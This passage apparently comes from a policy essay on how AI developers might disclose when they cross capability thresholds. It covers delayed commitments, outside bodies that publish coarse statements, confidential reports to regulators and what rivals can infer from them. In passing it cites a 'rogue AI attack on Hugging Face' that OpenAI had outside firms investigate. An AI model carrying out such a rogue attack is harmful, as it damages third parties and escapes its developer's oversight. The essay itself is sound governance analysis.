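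They would also have to trust the developer not to rewrite the rule when it became inconvenient. OpenAI wrote its own framework and said in August that it would revise it. A delay of perhaps a year before any change took effect would stop a developer from dropping its schedule in the week of a crossing. Penalties for early announcements, written into agreements with investors, could impose the cost of more than 15 in the first example. The penalties should not apply to warnings of real danger, but a developer eager to announce good news might then present it as a warning.

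An outside body could make the commitment stronger. The developer would report every crossing and its date to this body, which would publish only statements in a form both had agreed in advance. Drug companies do something similar when they hand trials to contract research organisations. Orlov and colleagues argue that this lets a company commit to future tests that it would otherwise be tempted to change. They predict that these trials are on average more informative than those companies run themselves, but come with a significant delay.

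The form of the statements would affect what outsiders could learn. Suppose the body said only, once a year, whether the developer had crossed at most two thresholds since the last statement. In the running example, a developer with a constant speed of 1.25 points a month gains 15 points a year, give or take 2.4, and would almost never cross three thresholds in one year. After one statement that it had crossed at most two, outsiders would know that its speed was below 2.5 points a month. After ten, they would know it was below 1.75, and no number of further statements would bring the limit below 1.67. Yearly reports of the exact number of crossings would narrow the speed to between 1.25 and 1.33 over the same ten years.

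The limit would also alert everyone, including rivals, to a lasting acceleration, though not to its size. If the developer's speed rose above 1.67 and stayed there, the developer would eventually cross three thresholds in a year, and the body would have to say so.

The body's staff would know the exact speed, so the developer would have to trust them not to leak or sell it. Unless the body had the right to inspect the developer's records, the public would have to trust the developer to report every crossing. It would also matter who paid for the work. OpenAI's use of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, after the July attack is a partial precedent. OpenAI promised that the two would publish the terms of their engagement with their findings, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters that OpenAI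 had still not disclosed. The two groups were also examining a single past event, which is easier than keeping a secret for years.

Confidential reports to a regulator would keep the dates from rivals and investors while showing the regulator exactly how fast the developer is progressing. This suits a developer that fears its competitors more than its regulator, but one that fears tougher rules would still face the full ratchet effect. The developer would have to trust the regulator to use the dates only for agreed purposes and to protect them from foreign spies and from later governments with other aims. The public would have to trust the regulator to act on the information, without being able to check whether it did.

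Rivals could still learn something by watching the regulator. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a developer has secretly crossed a threshold. They expect the regulator to issue emergency rules half the time if the developer has crossed it, and 5% of the time if not. Rivals should then raise their estimate to 81% if emergency rules appear and lower it to 18% if none do. To hide the developer's dates completely, the regulator would have to act on its own schedule, which it could not keep to in an emergency.
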